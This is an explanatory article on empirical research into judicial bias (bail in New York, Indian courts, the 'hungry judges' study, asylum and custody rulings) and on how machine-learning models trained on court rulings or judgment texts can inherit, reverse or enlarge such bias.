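The prospect of promotion can also change rulings. In *Courting the President* (2016), Black and Owens found that US appeals judges who were plausible candidates for the Supreme Court voted more in line with the president's preferences when a seat was vacant than at other times. Judges with no real chance of promotion did not change. Rachlinski and Wistrich also conclude that judges overreact to pressures such as promotion and the need to keep their seats.

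Ambition and loyalty are often hard to separate. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges on the International Court of Justice tend to vote for their home countries. The judges may want their governments to reappoint them, or they may struggle to see a dispute from another country's side. Epstein and Knight point out that both explanations predict the same votes.

### Bail decisions in New York

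Researchers can detect bias that judges share by comparing bail decisions with later events, which provide a standard independent of the judges. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) treats the legal aim of bail judges as releasing most defendants while minimizing pretrial misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again. Under that aim, a judge should release Black and white defendants at the same rate if they are equally likely to commit such misconduct.

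Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem by studying New York City, which assigns bail judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar group of defendants. To use invented figures, suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct among 16%, 18% and 20% of those they release. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all Black defendants gives an estimated misconduct rate of 22% for the whole group.

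With that figure, researchers can work out how a judge treats defendants of equal risk. Out of 100 Black defendants, 22 would misbehave and 78 would not. The judge who releases 90 of them, 18 of whom misbehave, has released 18 of the 22 who would misbehave (82%) and 72 of the 78 who would not (92%). Repeating the calculation for white defendants shows whether the judge treats the two groups differently at the same level of risk.

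Judges in New York released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the rate for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of those points, or 62%, to unequal treatment of equally risky defendants, and the rest to differences in risk. By their most conservative estimate, 87% of judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently. The 4.2 points are an average across judges, so they represent a shared bias that comparing judges with one another could not have measured.

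This result depends on extending the line correctly, since no judge released everyone. The method also counts new arrests as misconduct, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people, it overstates Black defendants' risk and probably understates the discrimination. It is hard to apply to sentencing, because no later event shows whether 24 months was the right sentence.

### A near-zero result from India

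The evidence for in-group bias looks weaker in a much larger sample. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) covers over 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. The records don't give anyone's religion or sex, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer these from names with over 97% accuracy. They compared similar defendants who faced the same charge in the same court and month but came before different judges.

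On average, defendants did no better before a judge of their own sex or religion, or before one with the same last name, a rough sign of caste. The data ruled out an average advantage larger than 0.6 percentage points, whereas studies with similar designs in other countries had often found 5 to 20 points. The journal version, which Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) published two years later, also found almost no bias when the victim and defendant belonged to different groups. Judges showed some favoritism toward defendants who shared their last name if the name was rare, but this affects few defendants.

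One possible reason for the contrast is that earlier research concentrated on the United States and Israel, where group identity may be unusually prominent in court. Another is that researchers abandon studies that find no bias, or journals reject them. Ash, Asher and colleagues pooled the earlier estimates and found signs that such studies were missing. The largest earlier study they found, with about 250,000 cases from Texas, also reported no bias by sex and only marginal bias by race. It is therefore unwise to assume that judges everywhere favor their own group, or that 5 to 20 points is typical.

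The Indian result does not show that the courts are fair to Muslims or women. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges were equally quick to convict Muslims, the comparison would show no difference between them. The average can also be near zero when a minority of judges favor their own group, as Yoresh and Zou found among judges who had lived through riots early in their careers.

### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence against judges is among the weakest. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers attributed this to mental fatigue. The idea that hungry judges are harsh soon became famous, helped by Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking,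 Fast and Slow*.

The explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed court staff and found that it was not. The judges usually heard prisoners without lawyers at the end of each session, and those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held when they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't report whether doing so made the effect smaller, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) notes in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*.

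Even a judge who never gets tired could produce a similar pattern. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulated a judge who hears cases in random order and takes a break when the next case would not fit into the time left. In the Israeli data, granting a request took an average of 7.4 minutes and refusing one took 5.2. Near the break there is often time for a refusal but not for a release, so the last cases in a session are mostly refusals. This explanation requires judges or their staff to know roughly how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. It also doesn't explain the high release rate at the start of the day.

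The size of the reported effect is another reason for doubt. It is 1.96 on a standard scale, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. By comparison, Glöckner cites laboratory estimates for mental fatigue of no more than 0.25. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* that the finding should be dismissed for this reason alone. He has written that if hunger affected people this strongly, it would cause minor chaos across society every day just before lunch.

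Criticisms of the hungry judge effect show that the data have other explanations, not that hunger has no influence, so Chatziathanasiou goes slightly too far in concluding that there is no effect. In bail hearings in one large American city, release rates fall modestly before lunch and dinner, but they don't recover after the meal, as they should if hunger were the cause. Fasting doesn't seem to make judges harsher either. Mehmood and colleagues, whose work Ash, Asher and colleagues describe, found that acquittals in Pakistan rose by 23 percentage points during Ramadan, though religious feeling may explain this better than hunger.

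Supporters of judicial AI often cite the Israeli study to argue that software could hardly be worse than people. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, responded to concerns about biased algorithms by mentioning hungry judges. Chatziathanasiou objects that citing the study this way makes almost any software look like an improvement and undermines trust in courts without good evidence. But Chatziathanasiou considers the evidence that ideology influences top courts robust. Supporters of AI who want to show that human judges are biased would do better to cite the bail study.

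### How often the judge matters

Many legal scholars think that at least 90% of cases are easy, meaning that the law and the facts settle them and any competent judge would reach the same result. Mahari and Lera report that jurists with different philosophies of judging agree on this figure, though it is an informed guess rather than a measurement. Rachlinski and Wistrich say that existing research provides no usable estimate of how many rulings politics or prejudice distorts. They add that this research probably makes judges look worse than they are, because researchers tend to look for failings.

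Mahari and Lera used 112,312 federal civil cases to study how far rulings depend on the judge. They trained a model on facts about the judge, such as party, workload and past rulings, along with the date and region of the case. It predicted the winner 56% to 65% of the time, depending on the type of case, compared with 50% for guessing. The date and region account for some of that improvement. In another test, they used only the precedents that each judge had cited in the first tenth of their cases. These citations significantly predicted later rulings in general for 6% to 8% of judges. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that this predictability doesn't prove that a particular judge is biased.

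The judge matters far more in some areas of law than others. In US asylum cases, some judges grant a high percentage of applications and others almost none. In sentencing, two judges can choose different prison terms even when guilt is obvious. According to research that Cohen and Yang cite, the difference between two typical judges was 17% of the average sentence before the federal sentencing guidelines and 11% in the first years under them.

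If most cases are easy, a small average effect can hide a large effect in the hard ones. For example, if the judge makes no difference in 90% of cases and two judges' overall conviction rates differ by 2 percentage points, their rates in the other 10% must differ by 20 points. By the same arithmetic, even the Indian study's upper limit of 0.6 points would allow an advantage of up to 6 points in the hard cases.

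## What a model learns when the ruling is the label

Showing that judges are biased doesn't show that a model trained on their rulings will be, though many people assume so. Muhlenbach and colleagues, for example, expect such models to be "tainted with these same biases". In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) analyzed this assumption mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on the label. If a model learns to predict a biased person's decisions, it treats the disfavored group worse the more biased that person is (bias inheritance). A model that learns from what happened after those decisions can instead treat the group better the more biased the person is (bias reversal).

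### A lower threshold for one group

Rambachan and Roth's model is about police searches. An officer decides whether to search a pedestrian for contraband, and four things describe each pedestrian:

- *X* is what the police record, such as age and the time and place of the stop.
- *U* is what the officer notices but doesn't record, such as nervous behavior.
- *R* is the pedestrian's group, 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people.
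- *Y* is 1 if the pedestrian is carrying contraband and 0 if not.

The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost *c* for each search. A biased officer also gains an extra amount τ (tau) from searching an African American, so τ measures the bias. The officer does best by searching whenever

probability of contraband, given *X*, *U* and *R* ≥ *c* − τ*R*

If *c* is 0.30 and τ is 0.10 (invented figures), the officer searches white pedestrians who are at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband, and African Americans who are at least 20% likely. The officer estimates everyone's probability correctly, and the bias lies entirely in the lower threshold. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.

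The same model fits bail. A judge replaces the officer, detention replaces the search, and the risk is that a released defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again (either is a "failure"). The judge may notice things the dataset doesn't record, such as how a defendant's family behaved at the hearing. A biased judge detains members of one group at a lower level of risk than members of other groups. The New York judges in the study by Arnold and colleagues may have been doing this when they treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently.

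### Training on the decision

Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 2 covers a model that learns to predict the officer's decision to search. Among African Americans with the same recorded facts, the predicted probability of a search rises or stays the same as the officer's bias, τ, grows. A more biased officer searches everyone a less biased officer would have searched, plus the people whose risk lies between the two officers' thresholds, and a model that predicts searches accurately reflects those extra searches.

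This result holds even if the officer's private information is poor or the contraband records are dishonest, because the model never uses the outcome. But the model must have data on group membership, or on other features that reveal it.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2021) that supports the theorem. They made several copies of one set of criminal cases and changed only the sentences, raising or lowering them in each copy by a known factor. They trained a separate model on each copy and gave all the models the same cases. The more the sentences in the copies differed, the more the models' outputs differed, so the models had learned the distortion. However, the distortion applied to every defendant, so it resembles a judge's general severity more than prejudice.

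### Training on what happens afterward

Theorem 1 covers a model that learns to predict contraband from past searches. As τ grows, the model's predicted risk for African Americans falls or stays the same, while its predictions for white people do not change.

Officers choose to search people who behave suspiciously, so the people they search are riskier than the recorded facts suggest, and a model trained on those searches overestimates the risk of everyone else. An officer who is more biased against African Americans also searches those who seem less suspicious and finds less on them, so the model overestimates African Americans' risk by less. If officers were so biased that they searched every African American, the model would learn African Americans' true risk from a representative sample but still overestimate the risk of white people.

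Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. In bail cases, courts learn outcomes only for the defendants they release. A judge biased against a group releases fewer of its members, but those released are especially safe, so the group's record looks good. Rambachan and Roth prove the equivalent result for hiring. A manager biased against African American applicants hires only the most promising of them, and a model trained on employees' performance then favors African American applicants.

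A hypothetical bail court shows both effects. Groups A and B are equally risky, with individual risk spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each. The judges know each defendant's risk, and they detain members of A whose risk is above 0.55 and members of B above 0.40. The model's only input is the defendant's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 50% | 50% |
| Detention rate, learned by a model trained on detention | 45% | 60% |
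| Failure rate among those released, learned by a model trained on failures | 27.5% | 20% |

Released members of A have risks from 0 to 0.55, averaging 0.275, and released members of B have risks from 0 to 0.40, averaging 0.20. A model trained on failures therefore rates B as the safer group, even though a model trained on detention rates B as the group to detain. If the judges had used the 0.55 cutoff for everyone, the failure rate would have been 27.5% in both groups, so their harsher cutoff for B made B look 7.5 percentage points safer.

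That favors B, but both failure rates are far below the true 50%, and B's is further off. A court that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 25% would detain all of A and none of B, although the groups are equally risky.

Developers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes instead of leaving those people out, and the result depends on how they do it. Counting every detained defendant as a failure gives failure rates of 60% for A and 68% for B, so B looks riskier again. Counting every detained defendant as a success gives 15% for A and 8% for B, so B looks safer. Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 3 shows that this second method has the opposite effect for searches. If developers assume that everyone the police didn't search was carrying nothing, the model inherits the officers' bias, because extra searches of African Americans produce extra finds.

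### When reversal fails

Reversal requires much more than inheritance does. One requirement is that the judge's private information predicts risk. If the judges in the invented court had detained a random 45% of A and a random 60% of B, the released defendants in both groups would have had an average risk of 50%, and a model trained on failures would have treated the groups alike.

The outcomes also have to be accurate. Suppose police watch B more closely, so that B's recorded failure rate is one and a half times the true rate. B's recorded rate is then 30% instead of 20%, above A's 27.5%, and the reversal disappears. This seriously limits any score based on arrests.

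If developers leave group membership out of the data but other features fully reveal it, nothing changes. If those features reveal it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the predictions for each group can move in either direction. They also warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping or judging one group's risk less accurately than another's, may work differently.

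Ordinary errors of judgment are less of a problem. Rambachan and Roth cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues suggesting that even experienced judges predict reoffending poorly. But they prove that reversal still occurs when judges make random errors of a fairly common kind, as long as the errors are unrelated to the person's true risk.

They also ran a simulation with records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search, so they knew what the police had found. They then simulated a less suspicious officer who would have skipped some of those searches, and hid the results of the skipped ones. To imitate bias, they gave this officer a lower threshold for searching African Americans. The simulated officer could use the real officer's stated reason for the stop, but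 the models could not.

As the bias grew, the model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of pedestrians, while the model trained on search decisions put more there. Rambachan and Roth programmed the officer's bias themselves, so this confirms that the mathematics works with realistic data but doesn't show that real officers discriminate this way.

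Reversal may therefore occur in some risk scores, but that is little reassurance about software that imitates rulings. Most rulings also have no later event that could serve as the label instead. Developers who want to predict such rulings have to train on the rulings themselves, and Rambachan and Roth expect models trained this way to inherit the judges' bias.

### When a yes-or-no answer changes the gap

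In the invented court, a model trained on detention rulings learns detention rates of 45% in A and 60% in B. If it outputs those percentages, it preserves the judges' 15-point gap. If it outputs only the more likely ruling, it predicts release for everyone in A and detention for everyone in B, which widens the gap to 100 points.

Training for accuracy encourages this. Always answering "release" for A agrees with the judges 55% of the time, while detaining a random 45% of A would agree with them only 50.5% of the time. For B, always answering "detain" agrees 60% of the time, while detaining a random 60% would agree 52% of the time. If developers score models by agreement with judges, the model that treats the groups most differently scores highest.

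The example is extreme because the model has no information besides the group. Suppose it also has a fact, such as a criminal record, that shows whether a defendant's risk is above or below 0.5. In the low-risk half, the judges detain nobody from A and 20% of B. In the high-risk half, they detain 90% of A and all of B. In both groups, the more likely ruling is now release for the low-risk half and detention for the high-risk half, so the gap disappears. If the model had each defendant's exact risk, it would reproduce the judges' two thresholds, and the original gap would return.

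| What the model has data on | Detained in A | Detained in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Group, and whether risk is above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Group and exact risk | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

A model that returns the likelier ruling can enlarge a bias, hide it or leave it unchanged. It is most likely to enlarge the bias when the recorded facts predict rulings poorly and the groups' rates lie on either side of the cutoff. If judges detained 30% of one group and 45% of another, a model given only each person's group would hide the difference by releasing everyone, because both rates are below 50%.

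The French alimony model of Muhlenbach and colleagues uses a cutoff: if it predicts that the court will refuse alimony, it sets the predicted amount to zero. But it predicted almost perfectly whether courts would grant alimony, so the cutoff can have done little to enlarge a gap between groups. Sentencing recommenders that predict a number of months don't need a cutoff. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts roughly the average sentence for similar defendants, so its predictions preserve any difference between groups at about its original size. Showing a judge a percentage instead of a yes or no avoids enlarging the gap only if the judge doesn't simply detain everyone above 50%.

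### Models of individual French judges

If models learn judges' habits, a model trained on one judge should predict that judge better than a model trained on many. Zambrano tested this on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes, but doesn't rank them. Among the 13 judges with the most rulings, the share of rulings that chose the mother ranged from 58% to 75%.

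Zambrano used a language model to extract facts from the judgments, including what each parent asked for, any history of abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Simpler models then used those facts to predict one of three outcomes: mother, father or shared. Zambrano trained a specialist model on the rulings of each of the 13 judges and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Because profiling named judges is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with dictionary words such as Orillon.

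The best specialist model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, and the general model reached 82.63%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that were right, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the model found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is low if either measure is low. For example, the general model predicted shared custody in 334 test rulings and was right in 201 of them, a precision of 60%. The judges had actually ordered shared custody in 238 rulings, so its recall was 84%. That gives an F1 of 70% for shared custody. The scores for father and mother were 87% and 91%, and the average of the three is 82.63%.

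About 67% of all the rulings favored the mother, so a model that always answered "mother" would be right about that often. But its average F1 would be only about 27%, because it would score zero for fathers and for shared custody, so the imbalance doesn't explain the high scores. The general model also didn't exaggerate the judges' preference for mothers. It chose the mother in 61% of test rulings, compared with the judges' 68%, because Zambrano had made the three outcomes more equal in number in the training data.

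The comparison between 92.85% and 82.63% is more doubtful. The 92.85% is the highest of 78 specialist scores, from 13 judges, three algorithms and two training runs. It comes from 63 test rulings by Orillon, only seven of which ordered shared custody. The model misclassified three rulings, and misclassifying one more shared-custody ruling as favoring the mother would have lowered its score to 90.0%. In the second run, the same algorithm scored 86.54% for the same judge. The general model's 82.63% also came from a different algorithm and different cases.

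Zambrano provides a better comparison by testing both kinds of model on the same judge's cases. The specialist beat the general model for all 13 judges with one algorithm and for nine with each of the other two. Its average lead was 3 to 6 points, depending on the algorithm. For Orillon, the general model scored higher, 88.59% to 86.54%, in the second run of the algorithm that had produced the record score.

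Even this smaller lead may not come entirely from the judges. Each child gets a separate ruling, and Orillon's 311 rulings come from only 154 cases. The test sets contain almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child rather than by family. If so, a specialist model could have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's. Siblings share their parents' circumstances and often go to the same home. The general model did not have this advantage on these cases, because its training data came from other judges.

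Most of the judges also sat in different cities, so a specialist model may have learned a court's customs or the local mix of families. Some patterns also transferred well between judges. A model trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.14% on the cases of a judge in Saint-Denis, on an island in the Indian Ocean, while the model trained on the Saint-Denis judge's own rulings scored 84.68%. The difference could be luck, since there were only 72 test rulings, but it doesn't fit Zambrano's conclusion that judges follow individual rules that can't easily be substituted for one another.

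The most useful inputs were what the parents requested and what the child wanted. Removing them lowered the score of one version of the general model from 79% to 61%, while removing evidence of abuse, neglect and other parenting problems made almost no difference. French judges may not go beyond what the parties ask for, so much of what the models learned was legally relevant.

The study moderately supports the claim that models can learn a particular judge's habits. It doesn't show that those habits are biases, because a judge may lawfully give more weight to a child's schooling than a colleague does. It also doesn't test whether models learn a bias that the judges share, because both kinds of model would learn it.

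### Asylum judges at the extremes

Zambrano finds further support in a study of Canadian refugee claims. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) analyzed 59,112 decisions published between 1996 and 2022, 27% of which granted protection. They also built a small dataset of decisions by six judges, three with very low grant rates and three with high ones. According to Zambrano, their model's F1 score rose from 89.8% on all the decisions to 93.8% on this subset. Zambrano concludes that the model had learned to replicate the judges' habits instead of legal reasoning.

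Some of the increase is automatic, because the three low-grant judges refused every claim and their names alone reveal the result. But they made only 212 of the subset's 592 decisions. The "high-grant" judges granted 165 of the other 380 claims, or 43%, and each of them refused more than half. A model that had only the judge's name would therefore do best by predicting refusal every time, for an average F1 of about 42%. To reach 93.8%, the model must have used a lot of other information. That information wasn't necessarily about the law, since Barale and colleagues found that details such as the hearing date were more useful for prediction than the legal grounds of the claim.

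Children and LGBTQIA+ claimants came disproportionately before the low-grant judges, and did much better before other judges. Zambrano concludes from this that the result depends more on luck than on merit. Barale and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that a disparity is unfair only if legitimate differences between the cases can't explain it, and they cite earlier work suggesting that judges may specialize in certain kinds of claim. Nationality and religion are also among the legal grounds for asylum, so differences between groups are harder to interpret than in sentencing.

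US asylum cases provide a larger test. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) trained models on about 480,000 decisions and tested them on another 120,000. Judges refused 65% of applications, so always predicting refusal would have been right that often. A model that had only the judge's identity was right 71% of the time. Adding the applicant's nationality raised accuracy to 76%, and using everything known when the case opened raised it to about 82%.

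The most predictable judges also held fewer hearings before deciding. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these judges may be making up their minds too early. They acknowledge that a judge who always refuses is predictable by definition, and that the court's database may leave out relevant facts.

Their interpretation assumes that courts assign asylum cases to judges at random. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that random assignment isn't enough to make judges' overall grant rates comparable. Some judges are more likely to get certain cases, such as those involving children, and judges who served in different years had different pools of applicants. Some applicants also learn who their judge is before deciding whether to apply for asylum, so a harsh judge may see fewer weak claims.

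Auerbach and Sobel instead compared each judge with colleagues who were due in the same court on the same day and could have received the same case. They used only applicants who had applied before a court assigned them a judge, which left about 92,000 cases from 16 courts. They found limited disparity between judges and substantial potential agreement. The agreement is "potential" because only one judge decides each case. Two judges who each grant half of their applications might agree on every case or on none, and the grant rates alone can't show which. Auerbach and Sobel narrow the possibilities by assuming that judges react to unrecorded evidence in broadly similar ways.

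Their method may make judges look more alike than they are. About 60% of the applications ended in neither a grant nor a denial, often because the applicant withdrew, and Auerbach and Sobel counted all of these as not granted. Still, their argument matters for anyone who trains a model with the judge's name as an input. If one judge gets weaker claims than another, and the data don't record how weak they are, the model will learn that this judge refuses more often. It will then overestimate the chance of refusal when that judge hears a strong claim, even if the judge isn't biased.

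## Bias in the wording of judgments

Models that predict rulings usually work from case descriptions that judges wrote when they already knew the result. Even a fair judge tends to include facts that support the result and leave out those that don't, and a biased judge may make the losing side's evidence sound weaker than it was. The description can therefore carry a judge's bias into the model, just as the ruling can.

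### Facts written by the judge

Developers usually try to keep the outcome of a case out of the text they give a model. Swiss judgments typically contain an introduction, the facts, the court's reasoning and the ruling. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a collection of these judgments for training models, uses only the facts as input, because predicting the result from the reasoning would be too easy to be useful. The facts become more general and condensed at each level of appeal, so the top court's version has been through several rounds of selection. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which covers UK employment disputes, also leaves out explicit information about the outcome, but its facts and claims are the judges' own summaries of what the parties said.

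*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) uses 657 Chinese civil cases to test how much the judge's account of the facts helps language models predict rulings. The models received the plaintiff's claims with either the parties' evidence or the facts the judge had found, and predicted whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. In one case, a landlord demanded about 142,000 yuan from a restaurant, and the two sides disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out. The restaurant offered evidence that it had left on May 31. The judge found that it was still there in early July and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan, including rent for June. A model given this finding doesn't have to predict which side the judge believed.

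GPT-4o was right on 50.7% of claims when given the evidence and 55.8% when given the judge's facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50.8% to 56.4%, while the smallest general model didn't improve. The judge's facts therefore reveal part of the answer, but far from all of it. The true difference may be larger, because Liu and colleagues also took their descriptions of the evidence from the judgments.

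Slanted descriptions can still produce an unbiased model. Suppose a judge unfairly disbelieves witnesses from a minority, writes that they were unreliable, and rules against the parties who called them. A model trained on these judgments can learn the sensible rule that parties with unreliable witnesses lose. If a neutral clerk describes the next case with a minority witness, the model's prediction may be fair, but if the same judge describes it, the bias returns through the description. If the judge had ruled the same way without mentioning reliability, the model would have had to predict the losses from something else, such as the witnesses' group.

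### Descriptions slanted toward guilt

In criminal cases, the slant may mostly favor the prosecution. Jeong and Lee (2026) argue in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* that the facts in criminal judgments largely follow the prosecution's account, and that models trained on them learn to accept it.

Training data also contain few acquittals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Guilt* that the standard Chinese datasets have only guilty verdicts. They tested DISC-LawLLM, a language model specialized in Chinese law, and found it was right in 61% of guilty cases and in none of the innocent ones.

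To counter this bias, the researchers took real convictions and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant would not be guilty. For example, a conviction for one type of illegal logging requires at least 10 cubic meters of timber, so the rewritten case might involve only 3. Other rewrites added self-defense or made the defendant too young to be criminally responsible. Five legal annotators checked samples and corrected mistakes. After training on 1,120 cases, half of them with innocent defendants, one model's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, though the innocent defendants in the test were also synthetic.

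Jeong and Lee tried the same approach on 3,412 real Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. Their main measure is the false guilty rate, the share of innocent defendants whom a model predicts to be guilty. For the model trained on synthetic cases, this rate was 9% on similar synthetic cases and 83% on the real acquittals.

Cases rewritten to make the defendant innocent can be too easy to recognize. In one, a husband chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building, continues until she no longer reacts, then locks the door and leaves because he thinks she is asleep. A model can learn to look for strange excuses like this. The description of one real acquittal contains no such obvious sign of innocence. A passenger punched the driver after an argument, the driver grappled with him, and the passenger hit his head when they both fell.

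The 83% is not good evidence that the model leans toward guilt, though. It predicted guilt for only 50% of the defendants whom the Korean courts had convicted, so it did worse than guessing. The model may have failed to transfer from rewritten Chinese cases to real Korean ones.

A better example is Qwen 2.5, a small general model that Jeong and Lee did not train further. They had it list the elements of the alleged crime and work through the legal questions in order. It predicted guilt for 84% of acquitted defendants and 90% of convicted ones, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. But the predictions depend on the prompt as well as on how the case is described. When they asked the same model only for a verdict on the Chinese cases, it predicted guilt for just 30% of defendants, whether they had been convicted or acquitted. A more direct test of slanted wording would give a model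 two accounts of the same case, one from each side.

### Adding a defense lawyer

Jeong and Lee propose adding a simulated defense lawyer when the model decides a case, rather than changing its training. One language model plays both roles, first deciding as judge whether the facts meet the definition of the crime. As lawyer, it looks for doubts, citing the facts, and then it decides again as judge. If the answer is still yes, the process repeats for justifications such as self-defense, and then for excuses such as insanity. If the lawyer succeeds at any stage, the judge acquits the defendant.

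The table shows the results for the real Korean cases. "Before" means the same model with the same steps but no lawyer.

| Model | Innocent predicted guilty, before | After | Guilty predicted innocent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

The lawyer greatly reduced false guilty predictions for two models and increased them for the third. With two commercial models, the false guilty rate fell from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly changed for GPT-4.1 mini (60% to 58%). The lawyer's role seems to matter, since replacing the lawyer with a critic who only checked the reasoning raised Qwen's false guilty rate from 23% to 56% in a test on synthetic cases.

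Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many defendants are innocent. Jeong and Lee cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their test, 62% of defendants were innocent. If only 10 of 1,000 defendants were innocent, Qwen's results suggest that adding the lawyer would save about 7 innocent people and free about 211 more guilty ones, or roughly 31 for each innocent person saved. The trade meets the ten-to-one standard only if about 3% or more of defendants are innocent.

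### Gender attitudes in judges' opinions

A judge's choice of words can reveal attitudes even when the ruling states the facts accurately. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) measured how strongly US appeals judges associated men with careers and women with families in their written opinions.

They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. A program calculates the numbers from which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. The direction from one word to another can also reflect how their meanings differ. For example, the step from "woman" to "man" is similar to the step from "queen" to "king".

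Here is an invented example with only two numbers per word. Suppose a program trained on one judge's opinions places the words as follows:

man (4, 1), woman (2, 3), career (5, 3), family (2, 4)

Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives the step (2, −2), and subtracting "family" from "career" gives (3, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two steps point in the same direction. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In this case it is

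(2 × 3 + (−2) × (−1)) / (√8 × √10) ≈ 0.89

so this judge's writing strongly associates men with careers. If "family" were at (3, 1) instead, the second step would be (2, 2) and the similarity would be 0.

Ash and colleagues call this similarity gender slant. They trained separate embeddings for each judge, with 300 numbers per word, and represented each of the four concepts with ten common words. Training the embeddings takes a lot of text, so they studied only the 139 judges whose opinions totaled at least 1.5 million words. The average slant was 0.19, and almost every judge's was positive.

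Appeals courts assign cases almost at random, so Ash and colleagues then compared judges who could have received the same cases. Judges whose slant was one standard deviation higher were 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights in cases about issues such as abortion and sex discrimination. That is about a third of the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees. The result held when they calculated slant without text from gender-related cases.

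Slant also predicted how judges treated female colleagues. The senior judge on a panel usually chooses who writes its opinion, and senior judges with a slant one standard deviation higher were 1.7 percentage points less likely to choose a woman. They also seemed to cite women's opinions less often, but that result disappeared in some checks.

The same increase in slant made judges 1 point more likely to overturn a female trial judge's decision, relative to a male trial judge's. Overall, appeals judges overturned women less often than men (15.7% against 18.0%), and higher slant narrowed that gap. Judges with high slant may therefore be too hard on women, or judges with low slant may be too hard on men. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

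They also have no evidence that making judges use less stereotyped language would change their votes. The correlation still matters for AI, because opinions on unrelated subjects contain clues to how a judge votes on women's rights. A model that reads a short statement of facts probably can't pick up much of this, because measuring the correlation took a lot of text. A language model trained on millions of pages of opinions could more easily absorb the stereotype.

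### A search for social bias in Swiss judgments

Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, searched the facts of cases in the *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* dataset for signs of social bias. They started with 70 English terms that experts had advised against using to describe people, translated them into German, French and Italian, and added related words. They then tested whether each term appeared unusually often in either dismissed or approved appeals.

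The court had dismissed 76.2% of the appeals in the training data. The French word for "victim" appeared 3,928 times, 79.7% of them in dismissed cases. The pattern for the German word was almost the same. Models trained on the judgments also associated both words with dismissal, even in appeals that had succeeded.

Wehnert and colleagues concluded that their findings were language artifacts instead of social bias. "Victim" is an ordinary word in court, and it happens to occur more often in dismissed appeals. Other results were inconsistent across languages. The German word for "housewife" was associated with approval and the Italian one with dismissal, while the words for "Arab" or "Arabic" were associated with dismissal in French and approval in German. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, because the test could flag up to one in ten unrelated words for each outcome.

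This doesn't show that the judgments are free of social bias. Judges rarely need insulting terms to treat a group badly, and a search for such terms can't detect facts that a judge left out. The researchers also did not identify which party each word described, so "victim" could refer to the person appealing or their opponent.

### What published judgments leave out

Many civil disputes end in a settlement, so no judge writes a ruling. This can hide a court's bias. If tenants know that a court favors landlords, they may settle unless their cases are very strong. Those who go to trial might then win as often as tenants in a fair court, and the rulings used to train a model would show no sign of the bias.

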